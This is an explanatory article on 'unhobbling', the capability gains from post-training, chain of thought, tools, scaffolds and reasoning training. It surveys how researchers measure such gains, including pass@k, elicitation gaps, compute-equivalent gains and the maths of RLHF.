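# Unhobbling language models: how much capability is unlocked after pretraining

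## What does it mean to say that a language model is hobbled?

"Unhobbling" is a term for changes that let a language model use abilities it already has or could easily gain. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, introduced it in June 2024 in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that a language model comes out of its main training able to do more than it normally shows, because something fairly simple holds it back. For example, it may have to answer immediately, lack a calculator, or not yet be trained to answer questions. Removing the obstacle improves performance sharply, often for a small fraction of what a bigger model would cost. If he is right, a model's score at release can badly understate what people will get out of it a year later.

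### How developers build and run a model

A language model predicts text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To write, it picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The text that a user supplies at the start is the prompt. If the prompt is $x$ and the output is $y_1, \dots, y_N$, then

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

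which means that each new token depends on the prompt and on everything the model has written so far.

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers, often billions, that determine its predictions) so that it gets better at predicting each next token in a vast body of text. The result is a base model. Post-training covers all later training, such as fine-tuning on examples of good answers, or reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Many users then run the finished model inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools, manages its input text and runs it in a loop.

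Training a language model and using it both take calculation, which costs money. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to make the model, and inference compute is the amount that each use takes. People in the field usually compare these amounts in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. They compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

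A base model can fail to answer a question that it is easily capable of answering. The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). The prompt was to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3, a base model from 2020, responded with more requests of the same kind: explain gravity to a six-year-old, explain relativity, explain the big bang, explain evolution. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model was guessing how the text would go on "if this was text on a random webpage". On a webpage, a line like that could easily belong to a list of exercises, so the output is quite a sensible prediction even though it doesn't answer the request.

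The example alone does not prove that GPT-3 could have explained the moon landing. That would take a case where it did so. OpenAI noted that users could get GPT-3 to do many tasks with carefully written prompts. A prompt that imitates a page from a children's book about Apollo 11, for instance, makes an explanation the likely continuation. OpenAI then post-trained GPT-3 on human demonstrations and on human rankings of its outputs. The resulting model, InstructGPT, answered the moon-landing request directly. OpenAI said the training "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, reasoning that it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining and so could teach the model little that was new. Aschenbrenner's essay, published two years later, has the same core idea.

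### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner wanted to explain the progress from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023 and project it to 2027, so he split that progress into three parts.

One is compute. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, he put GPT-4's training compute at 3,000 to 10,000 times that of GPT-2, or about 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude. Another is algorithmic efficiency, meaning better methods that produce an equally good base model from less compute, which he put at 1 to 2 orders of magnitude over the same period. The two can be added because a method that cuts the necessary compute tenfold has the same effect as ten times more compute. Together they come to 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude of what he called "effective compute".

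The remaining part, unhobbling, gets more out of an existing base model, whereas algorithmic efficiency produces a better base model. His analogy is a person who has to answer a hard mathematics problem with the first thing that comes to mind. Most people would do badly, and would do far better with a scratchpad. Developers were in effect denying their models the scratchpad until chain of thought came into use, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer.

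His list of unhobblings, with the evidence he gave for each, runs as follows.

| Technique | Obstacle it removes | Aschenbrenner's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | The base model continues text instead of answering | Human raters preferred a small model with RLHF to one over 100 times larger without it |
| Chain of thought | The model must answer at once | Worth more than a tenfold increase in effective compute on mathematics and reasoning |
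| Scaffolds | The model gets one pass, with no planning or criticism | On SWE-bench, a test of real software-engineering tasks, GPT-4 solved about 2% alone and 14–23% inside the Devin scaffold |
| Tools | The model has no calculator, browser or way to run code | ChatGPT could by then browse and run code; he gave no figure |
| Longer context | The model can take in only a few pages at a time | From 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to over a million in Gemini 1.5 Pro |
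| Better post-training | Earlier post-training left ability unused | After its release GPT-4 rose from about 50% to 72% on MATH, a set of competition problems |

He also cited two broader results. A survey by Epoch AI found that techniques of this kind were typically equivalent to 5 to 30 times more effective compute on many benchmarks. METR, an organisation that evaluates models, tested GPT-4 on its own agentic tasks, in which a model has to act over many steps. The base model scored 5%, the version that OpenAI post-trained for release scored 20%, and better post-training, tools and scaffolds raised the score to nearly 40%. Aschenbrenner concluded from all this that the gains from unhobbling were at least of "roughly similar magnitude" to those from compute and from algorithmic efficiency. He also called unhobbling the hardest of the three to quantify, and granted that it is difficult to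 place on the same scale as the others.

That admission considerably weakens the conclusion. A factor of 5 to 30 is 0.7 to 1.5 orders of magnitude, which matches his figure for algorithmic efficiency but falls well short of the 3.5 to 4 orders he credits to compute. Several techniques would have to multiply each other's effects to make up the difference, and he doesn't measure their combined effect in units of compute. The hundredfold figure for RLHF is larger, but it measures which answers raters liked. Jeremy Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"*, reported that InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 on some academic benchmarks. So "roughly similar" is best read as an informed guess.

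He has been more accurate about the direction of progress. In 2024 he listed the remaining hobbles: models had no long-term memory, could not operate a computer, mostly did not think before answering, and could not work independently on a problem for a day. He expected developers to remove these, and thought that longer thinking alone might help as much as several orders of magnitude more pretraining. The second *International AI Safety Report* (2026) found that improvements in general-purpose AI were increasingly coming from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training.

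### Drawn out, lent or newly taught

Aschenbrenner defines unhobbling as "unlocking latent capabilities and giving them tools". In a footnote, he adds that the internet holds very few records of a person's complete reasoning over a month of work, so a model would need a new kind of training to *learn* the skills for long projects. The word therefore covers three claims that need different evidence: that the base model already had the ability and something drew it out, that a tool or program supplied the ability from outside, or that the base model lacked the ability and training that took little compute added it.

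To show that training drew out an ability the model already had, one has to show that the training added very little. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* tests this directly by fine-tuning models while letting only a few randomly chosen parameters change. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. A hundred numbers seem too few to contain a skill like reading comprehension, but they could well be enough to make the model use a skill it already has. The result does not extend to abilities that take much heavier training, because the gap is measured against ordinary fine-tuning.

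A **lent** ability comes from a tool, and the model may have no latent form of it, just as a person who uses a calculator may not be able to do the arithmetic alone. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) gives synthesising chemicals and playing Minecraft as examples of tasks that models can perform inside scaffolds but that a bare model, with only text in and text out, cannot. The paper gives no compute-equivalent gain for these tasks (the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match a technique's effect) because there is no baseline to compare with. The natural evidence for a lent ability is a comparison of the same model with and without the tool, but the difference rarely comes from the tool alone. The model also has to write a well-formed request and use what comes back, which post-training usually prepares it to do, so most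 gains from scaffolds are only partly lent.

Abilities that fine-tuning teaches are hard to tell apart from those it draws out. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) defines fine-tuning as *eliciting* when it surfaces structure the model already had, and as *teaching* when it adds predictive structure the model lacked. Accuracy alone cannot separate the two. It rises with more training data in both cases, and it can start from the same score, because a latent ability that never shows looks the same as a missing one. The distinction matters a lot for safety, because someone with few resources may be able to unlock a dangerous ability that is latent, while the barrier to teaching a new one is higher and more predictable.

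Their alternative is to count bits. Before each training example, record how improbable the model found the correct label, as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave. Then update the model on that example and go on to the next. At the end, subtract from each of these losses the average loss of the finished model on fresh examples, and add up what is left:

$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\right].$$

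Here $\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i)$ is the loss on example $i$ just before the update, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the finished model's loss on new data. This excess stops accumulating after a few examples if the model needs only a hint, but keeps accumulating if the model has a lot to learn. *Bits That Count* applies the measure to several model families and to tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning, and reports that eliciting takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. Sometimes a few bits from a single example unlocked a large share of a model's best score. In controlled experiments, the pattern depended on whether the model had relevant prior knowledge.

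This also weakens OpenAI's old argument that training after pretraining teaches a model little because there is so little of it. Two percent of GPT-3's pretraining is still enormous compared with a few bits, so that much training could still teach the model something new.

### Is the idea too loose to measure?

Aschenbrenner wrote that GPT-4's "raw intelligence" was mostly there, at about the level of a smart high-school student, and that hobbling caused most of its limitations. Critics have objected that this claim, which is central to his essay, can't be proved wrong, because any failure by GPT-4 can be counted as another hobble. The objection seems right when the claim is stated this broadly.

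The "superficial alignment hypothesis", a narrower academic claim, has had a similar problem. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that post-training mostly teaches it which format to use. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) makes a strong claim of this kind, that post-training "in fact does not add much". *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities", so supporters and critics were arguing about different things. Supporters cited how few examples, or how few changed parameters, a model needs. Critics took the hypothesis to mean that a little fine-tuning should bring a model to its best performance, and showed that it generally doesn't.

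One answer is to define an ability by what a model *would* do under stated conditions. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose, roughly, that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when "trying" to. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) instead sorts tasks by a model's chance of success into those that are practically impossible, those that are reliably solvable, and those in between. A hobbled ability would typically fall in the middle group.

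Vergara-Browne and colleagues go furthest towards a number. They fix a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, and define

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \text{length of the shortest program that reaches } \delta \text{ on } T \text{ with access to } \theta.$$

The program's length includes any prompt, training data or extra parameters it carries. If a task is hard to solve from scratch but a short program solves it with the model's help, then most of what the task requires must be in the model. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, three base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% with an empty prompt. The largest of them, Olmo3-32B, reached 72.2% with a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), which puts an upper limit on how much information the model lacked for that score.

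The same experiments count somewhat against the view that post-training adds next to nothing. As a base model, SmolLM3, the smallest of the three, needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best GSM8K score. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little further difference, so the ability had become far easier to reach. But the best score also rose, from 58.4% to 82.8%. Some of this gain may have come from GSM8K's own training problems, which were included in the post-training data.

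Two difficulties remain. The theory doesn't specify how short a program must be for an ability to count as latent, and the paper deliberately sets no cut-off. There is also no procedure guaranteed to find the shortest program, so every measured length is an upper bound. Finding a short program that works proves that the ability was within easy reach, but a failed search proves much less, because a shorter program may exist that nobody has tried.

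## How can an improvement made after pretraining be measured?

Researchers can measure an unhobbling technique by running a benchmark with and without it and subtracting the scores. The difference is hard to interpret because scores also depend on how many tries the model gets and how well the tester sets it up, and because points on different benchmarks aren't equivalent. Researchers can state the number of tries and look for the best set-up. To compare gains across benchmarks, they convert points into equivalent amounts of training compute. Many of the headline figures for unhobbling, and many of the problems with those figures, come from this conversion.

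### Counting attempts

A language model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so it can fail a problem on one try and solve it on the next. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k,$$

because $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that all $k$ attempts fail. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time looks hopeless by pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy. Over 256 tries, its chance of at least one correct answer is $1-0.98^{256}$, or about 99%.

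A benchmark's pass@k is the chance of solving a problem at least once in k attempts, averaged over all its problems, so it can't be calculated from average accuracy alone. A model with 2% accuracy has a pass@256 of 99% if each attempt has a 2% chance of success on every problem, but only 2% if the model always solves the same 2% of problems and never solves the others. Pass@k can therefore distinguish an ability that rarely shows from one that is missing, which average accuracy cannot do.

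The usual way to estimate it, which *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) credits to the paper on OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, is to generate $n$ attempts at a problem, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, and count the $c$ correct ones. The estimate is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ attempts that contain no correct one. With two correct answers out of ten, for example, the estimate of pass@5 is 78%. Putting the observed 20% into the first formula would give 67%, and this method underestimates pass@$k$ on average.

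Testing large values of $k$ takes a lot of compute, because the method needs at least $k$ attempts at every problem. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that the standard methods for extrapolating from fewer attempts predict poorly, partly because the hardest problems determine the result and a small sample contains few successes on them. Even when there are enough attempts, *Don't Pass@k* (2025) warns that rankings of models become unstable as $k$ approaches $n$. The formula also does not apply if the model sees the outcome of one attempt before making the next.

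Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k attempts is right, even if nobody could tell which one, so it measures what a model can reach rather than what a user would get. It also rewards guessing. Random guessing among four options has a 99% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 16 tries.

The choice of $k$ can affect whether a technique appears to work. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small language models on human chess games and then applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 substantially across the four model sizes they compared, from 20 million to 680 million parameters. Pass@16 rose sharply at first for the smallest model, but for the larger ones it stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell a little.

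### The elicitation gap

A model's score also depends on the prompt, tools and settings that testers choose. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and the score it would reach with better elicitation. In the GPT-4 tests that Aschenbrenner cited, METR (2024) found a gap of almost 20 percentage points for the released model. Nobody knows the best score a model can reach, so any gap that testers find is a lower bound on the real one.

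Testers can also overstate a gap by adjusting prompts and scaffolds until they suit the particular test questions. To prevent this, METR's guidelines have testers develop their methods on one set of tasks and take the final score on another. The score is meant to reflect what "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement" could bring out. How much enhancement is plausible is a judgement, and careful testers could easily disagree about it.

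Most published scores come with too little information to estimate the gap. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Among the papers on reasoning models whose full text they could examine, only 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was on or off during testing. This matters because small losses can compound. They illustrate this with a test that falls slightly short on nine counts, such as the prompt, the tools or the model version. If the model keeps 95% of its performance on each, it keeps 63% overall, and at 90% it keeps 39%. They acknowledge that treating the nine as independent is a simplification, since a good scaffold can make up for a weak prompt.

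### Converting points into compute

A gap in percentage points still can't be compared across benchmarks. Ten points on a test of competition mathematics might represent years of progress, and ten points on a general-knowledge quiz might represent very little. In December 2023 Tom Davidson and three colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, the survey from which Aschenbrenner took his factor of 5 to 30. The procedure has four steps:

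1. Train a model with compute $C$, as efficiently as possible, and measure its score without the technique.
2. Measure the score $p^*$ of a model trained with the same compute, but with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute $C'$ that a model would need to reach $p^*$ without the technique.
4. Divide: the compute-equivalent gain is $C'/C$.

Step 3 needs a curve that relates compute to score. The simplest assumption is that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, $s$. A technique that adds $\Delta$ points then has a gain of

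$$\frac{C'}{C} = 10^{\Delta/s}.$$

Suppose a tenfold increase in compute adds 12 points to a benchmark score and the technique adds 9. The gain is $10^{9/12}$, or about 5.6 times. On a benchmark where tenfold compute adds only 3 points, the same 9 points count as a gain of $10^{9/3}$, or 1,000 times. The technique adds the same number of points in both cases, but the second figure is larger because extra compute raises that benchmark's score less. If extra compute adds nothing, the gain has no finite value.

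Real estimates can differ just as widely. One technique in the survey improves a verifier, a model that rates candidate solutions to mathematics problems, by having people label each step of the training solutions. It added 8 points on a benchmark where a 200-fold increase in compute had added 20, so Davidson and colleagues estimated its gain at $200^{8/20}$, or about 8. For LATS, a scaffold that searches through possible courses of action, they used a question-answering test. LATS scored 39 points more than an earlier scaffold, and moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, roughly a tenfold increase in compute, added 15 points, which gives a gain of $10^{39/15}$, or about 400. They called this figure very uncertain because it rests on a line through two models, and they left it out of their summary table.

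### What the 2023 survey found

Davidson and colleagues used results from the papers that introduced the techniques instead of running their own experiments. They usually looked for a smaller model with the technique that beat a larger one without it. The ratio of the two models' training compute is a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer is a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to call tools such as a calculator and a search engine. On some benchmarks it beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those benchmarks is more than about 20-fold.

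In the table of main results, the one-time cost is the compute for any extra training, as a share of the original training compute. The running cost is the cost of using the model with the technique, as a multiple of the cost without it.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | More than 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions | About 0.1% | 1× |
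| WebGPT: training to use a web browser | More than 13 on question answering | About 0.01% | 1× |
| Retrieving similar text from a database | More than 43 on one text-prediction dataset, lower on others | Under 3.3% | Under 1.1× |
| Putting solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on SuperGLUE, a language-understanding test, lower on others | None | 5–50× in three cases |
| Chain of thought | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10× |
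| LATS | More than 10 on HumanEval, a programming test | None | About 80× |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | More than 26 on mathematics | About 0.05% | 200× |
| Verifier trained on step-by-step labels | About 8 over an ordinary verifier | About 0.001% | 1× |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science benchmarks, more than 67 on harder mathematics | About 10% | 1× |
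| The same, plus a majority vote over many answers | More than 6 on science, more than 2,000 on harder mathematics | About 10% | Over 16× and over 64× |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% | 1× |
| InstructGPT | More than 3,900 at following instructions, more than 130 on some benchmarks, none on many others | About 0.31% | 1× |

Several of these numbers depend more on which models were available than on the techniques. The number 26 appears twice because the largest GPT-3 model has 26 times as many parameters as one of the smaller GPT-3 models, and 67 is the ratio between the largest and smallest models in Google's PaLM family. A lower bound obtained this way cannot exceed the ratio between the largest and smallest models that the original researchers tested, so a much better technique might have produced the same number.

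InstructGPT's 3,900 is the product of two such ratios, about 30 for fine-tuning on human demonstrations and 130 for the reinforcement learning that followed. A footnote to the same calculation instead multiplies 4 by 130 to get 520, so the exact number is doubtful. The calculation uses raters' preference as its score, which the training had directly optimised. Making GPT-3 larger had done little to raise that score, so the divisor in the exponent was small.

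Some of the gains also look smaller once running costs are counted. A model with 6 billion parameters and a verifier can beat one with 175 billion, which is where the second 26 comes from. But the verifier has to rate 100 candidate solutions, and the whole procedure costs about 200 times as much as one answer from the small model. The large model would produce an answer for less than a sixth of that, since the cost of running a model grows roughly in proportion to its size. The small model with its verifier saves money only for someone who needs few answers and would otherwise have to pay to train the large one. Toolformer doesn't have this drawback because its running cost hardly changes.

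### How far the result depends on the yardstick

The baseline curve can badly distort the result in either direction, as the survey's own data show. Besides lower bounds, Davidson and colleagues fitted straight lines to the scores of PaLM models to get exact values for the fine-tuning on scientific text. They got 5 on GSM8K and 1,700 on the harder MATH, although both benchmarks test mathematics and the model and training were the same. With majority voting added, the values were 6 and 1.2 million. The 1.2 million is not credible, and Davidson and colleagues themselves call some of these values implausibly high.

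The choice of model family matters about as much. The survey's first estimate for chain of thought used PaLM, whose largest model had too little training data for its size. Scaling up PaLM therefore improved it less than it should have, which inflated the estimated gain from any technique compared with scaling. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with newer models from Anthropic, the gain fell from more than 9 to between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight benchmarks. The new benchmarks also contained less mathematics, so the model family isn't the only reason for the drop. The result on the eighth benchmark, a set of algebra problems, was invalid. Without chain of thought, the larger model scored lower than the smaller one, so the fitted line sloped downwards and the method gave a gain of 0.05, which would normally mean that the technique did harm.

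A single number also leaves out the effect of scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) replaces it with a function $f(C)$: the improved method needs only $C/f(C)$ of compute to match what the old method achieves with $C$. The gain from replacing the older LSTM with the Transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times at $10^{15}$ operations of training compute and 26 times at $3\times10^{16}$. Gains from unhobbling techniques can also depend on scale, and chain of thought usually helps larger models more. A gain measured on a small model in 2022 may therefore be a poor guide to the gain on a large one in 2026.

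Researchers can measure an improvement most cleanly with a controlled experiment, training the same kind of model at several sizes with and without the change. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes such an experiment on a scaled-down GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Three improvements to the model's design and computation together gave a gain of about 3.5 times, while another, which saves memory in larger models, gave no gain in training at that size. But the experiment measured how well the model predicted text and did not include post-training. For techniques applied after pretraining, researchers still rely mostly on comparing models that companies have released.

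### Reasoning models

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI published the best-known estimate of this kind in August 2025, in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. A reasoning model is trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024. Ho and Berg tried to estimate how much more pretraining GPT-4o, probably o1's predecessor, would have needed to perform as well as o1.

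Researchers fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens at the top and bottom, to the training compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models. A sigmoid suits benchmark scores better than a straight line, which would eventually pass 100%. They used the curve to estimate how much training compute a model without reasoning training would need to match o1, then divided that by GPT-4o's training compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, the ratio was about 9.

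Ho and Berg repeated this on two sets of competition mathematics problems and with other pairs of models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The results suggested that adding reasoning was equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by between 1 and 100, with a central value of around 10. They thought it most likely required less than 20% more training compute.

The range is wide partly because outsiders do not know how the companies built the models in each pair. OpenAI may have developed o3, a later reasoning model, from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. Treating Claude 3.7 Sonnet as Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training is also a guess, although Anthropic described the newer model, with its extended thinking turned off, as an upgrade of the older one. If a company improved anything else between the two models, the estimated gain from reasoning includes that improvement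 too.

Another error probably works in the opposite direction. Later GPT models had better training methods as well as more compute, so the fitted curve attributes some of the methods' improvement to compute. This makes the curve too steep and the estimated gain too small. The sigmoid is also unreliable near the top, where it is almost flat. If ten times the compute lifts a model from 50% to 73%, then moving from 50% to 55% is equivalent to 1.6 times the compute, while moving from 94% to 99% is equivalent to about 70 times. A few wrong answer keys in the benchmark could therefore change an estimate near the top enormously.

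To see how widely reasoning helps, Ho and Berg also compared the average scores of reasoning models and their counterparts across Epoch AI's collection of benchmarks. About 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, including one that tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken. Scores on most of the others improved by more than 5 points. This is fairly strong evidence that the gain isn't confined to mathematics, but benchmarks tend to have answers that a program can check, and reasoning training works best on such tasks. A central value of 10 could well be too high for writing, or for work where nobody can quickly say what the right answer is.

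### Training or longer thinking?

A reasoning model has had more training than its predecessor and writes far more text before it answers. The compute-equivalent gain combines both effects into a single amount of training compute, although the developer pays for the extra text every time someone uses the model.

Ho and Berg tried to separate the effects of training and longer output using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with its long thinking on or off. They attributed the improvement with thinking off to training, and the further improvement with thinking on to the longer output. The two contributed roughly equally. Because the two gains multiply, each would be about 3.2-fold if they contributed equally to a tenfold gain.

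The philosopher Toby Ord disputed this in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025). He pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes about twice as much as its predecessor even when its long thinking is off, so some of the gain Ho and Berg had attributed to training came from extra writing. Using the same data, Ord drew a line relating the newer model's score to the number of tokens it writes, then measured how far below that line the older model fell. That distance is the benefit of training when both models write the same number of tokens.

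| Benchmark | Points from training at equal length | Points from longer output | Share from longer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME, a mock mathematics competition | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Ord's correction seems right, though limited, and it matters for anyone who has to pay for the answers, because the longer chains of thought cost up to 30 times as much per question on the hardest MATH problems. But training still mattered, because, as Ord says, it taught the newer model to use such long chains productively. The older model could not have gained 28 points simply by writing 30 times as much. The larger part of the gain needed both the training and the longer chains, and there is no uniquely correct way to divide it between them. Ord's figures also come from one pair of models and are in percentage points, while Ho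 and Berg divided a factor of compute.

The benefit of a tenfold increase in compute also depends on where a developer uses it. Ord's later analysis of OpenAI's reasoning models, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimated that matching the benefit of 100 times more inference compute typically takes 10,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning. It is therefore safer to report a compute-equivalent gain together with the inference compute at which it was measured, as the 2023 survey did.

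### Estimates from 2026

No newer figure has replaced the tenfold estimate. When Anson Ho reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he still listed the survey's 5 to 30 times for individual post-training techniques and about 10 times for early reasoning models. The only yearly rate he found for post-training was Anthropic's informal estimate of threefold, given without a supporting argument. Companies publish too little about their post-training compute for outsiders to fit a trend. Ho himself guessed that better methods and data of every kind, before and after pretraining, cut the compute needed for a given level of ability about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

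Other work in 2026 tracks progress over time without converting it into compute. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted curves to four measures that each cover many models. On three of them, two straight lines fit best, one for models without reasoning and one for models with it. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. One of the three measures is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. According to Epoch AI, its top score rose by 14 points a year from the first reasoning models to September 2026, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

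The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. This test gives a model five attempts to submit working machine-learning code, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on conditions like these, but Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier results for comparison, so it could have missed a change. Using trend lines avoids having to guess how GPT-4o would have scored with ten times the pretraining, but it cannot isolate the effect of any one technique, because reinforcement learning, longer chains of thought and higher spending on inference all arrived within the same few months.

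## What do instruction training and human feedback add to a base model?

Supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turns a predictor of web text into an assistant. The effects of these two methods, the oldest in post-training, are easier to isolate than those of newer ones because researchers have compared the same models before and after. People like the assistant's answers far more than the base model's, and the assistant does much better on tasks that take many steps, but its scores on multiple-choice exams barely change.

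### How the training works

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the procedure that OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. It begins with demonstrations. OpenAI's contractors, about 40 people, wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, some from customers and some of their own. Fine-tuning then works like pretraining, except that the model learns to predict only the contractors' answers. For a prompt $x$ and a demonstration $y$ of $N$ tokens, training lowers the loss

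$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to each token. The loss is small if the model would probably have written what the contractor wrote.

Next come comparisons. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. A second network, the reward model, learns from these pairs to give every answer a score $r$. Its loss on one pair is

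$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the contractor preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the scores into a predicted probability that a person will prefer $y_w$. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. In tests, reward models predicted the contractors' choices about 72% of the time, and about 70% for contractors whose rankings were not in the training data. That sounds low, but the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

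The last stage is reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model answers about 31,000 new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The full objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pretrain}}\left[\log \pi_{\text{RL}}(x)\right].$$

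The $\beta$ term penalizes drifting from the fine-tuned model. If training makes an answer ten times as likely as it was, the penalty for that answer is $\beta \ln 10$, or about $2.3\beta$. Without this penalty, training would tend to find odd answers that the reward model overrates. The $\gamma$ term mixes in ordinary pretraining text so that the model doesn't get worse at predicting it.

The drift penalty limits what RLHF can add. Leaving out the pretraining term, the model that does best on this objective is

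$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, the best model gives the same answers as the starting model, but in different proportions. Suppose the starting model gives a good answer 1% of the time, and this answer scores $5\beta$ more than any other. The ideal trained model gives it about 60% of the time. But if the starting chance was one in a billion, it rises only to about one in seven million.

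A small $\beta$ allows much larger changes, so the formula doesn't prove that RLHF can only draw out what is already there. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that supervised fine-tuning can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced by itself, if the demonstrations are good enough. Researchers therefore have to test case by case whether an ability was latent, rather than infer it from the training method.

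### What InstructGPT gained

Raters preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They judged whether each answer was what the customer wanted, rating its overall quality from 1 to 7 and noting, among other things, whether it followed the instruction, kept to any stated limits and invented facts. More than half of the prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% were classification or question answering. A small model that attempts the task can easily beat a large one that responds by writing more prompts, so the raters' preference is no evidence that the small model knows as much.

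A fairer comparison adds text before each prompt to help GPT-3 follow instructions. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best text to use. The largest InstructGPT won 85% of comparisons against GPT-3 without this text and 71% against GPT-3 with it. Two hours of prompt writing removed a good part of InstructGPT's advantage, and more work might have reduced it further.

Other results also suggest that much of the ability was latent. InstructGPT could often follow instructions in French and answer questions about program code, although more than 96% of its training data was in English and very little involved code. In one example from Ouyang and colleagues, GPT-3 already answered the question about code in roughly half of its attempts. But InstructGPT was more accurate on tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, making things up 21% of the time, compared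 with 41% for GPT-3.

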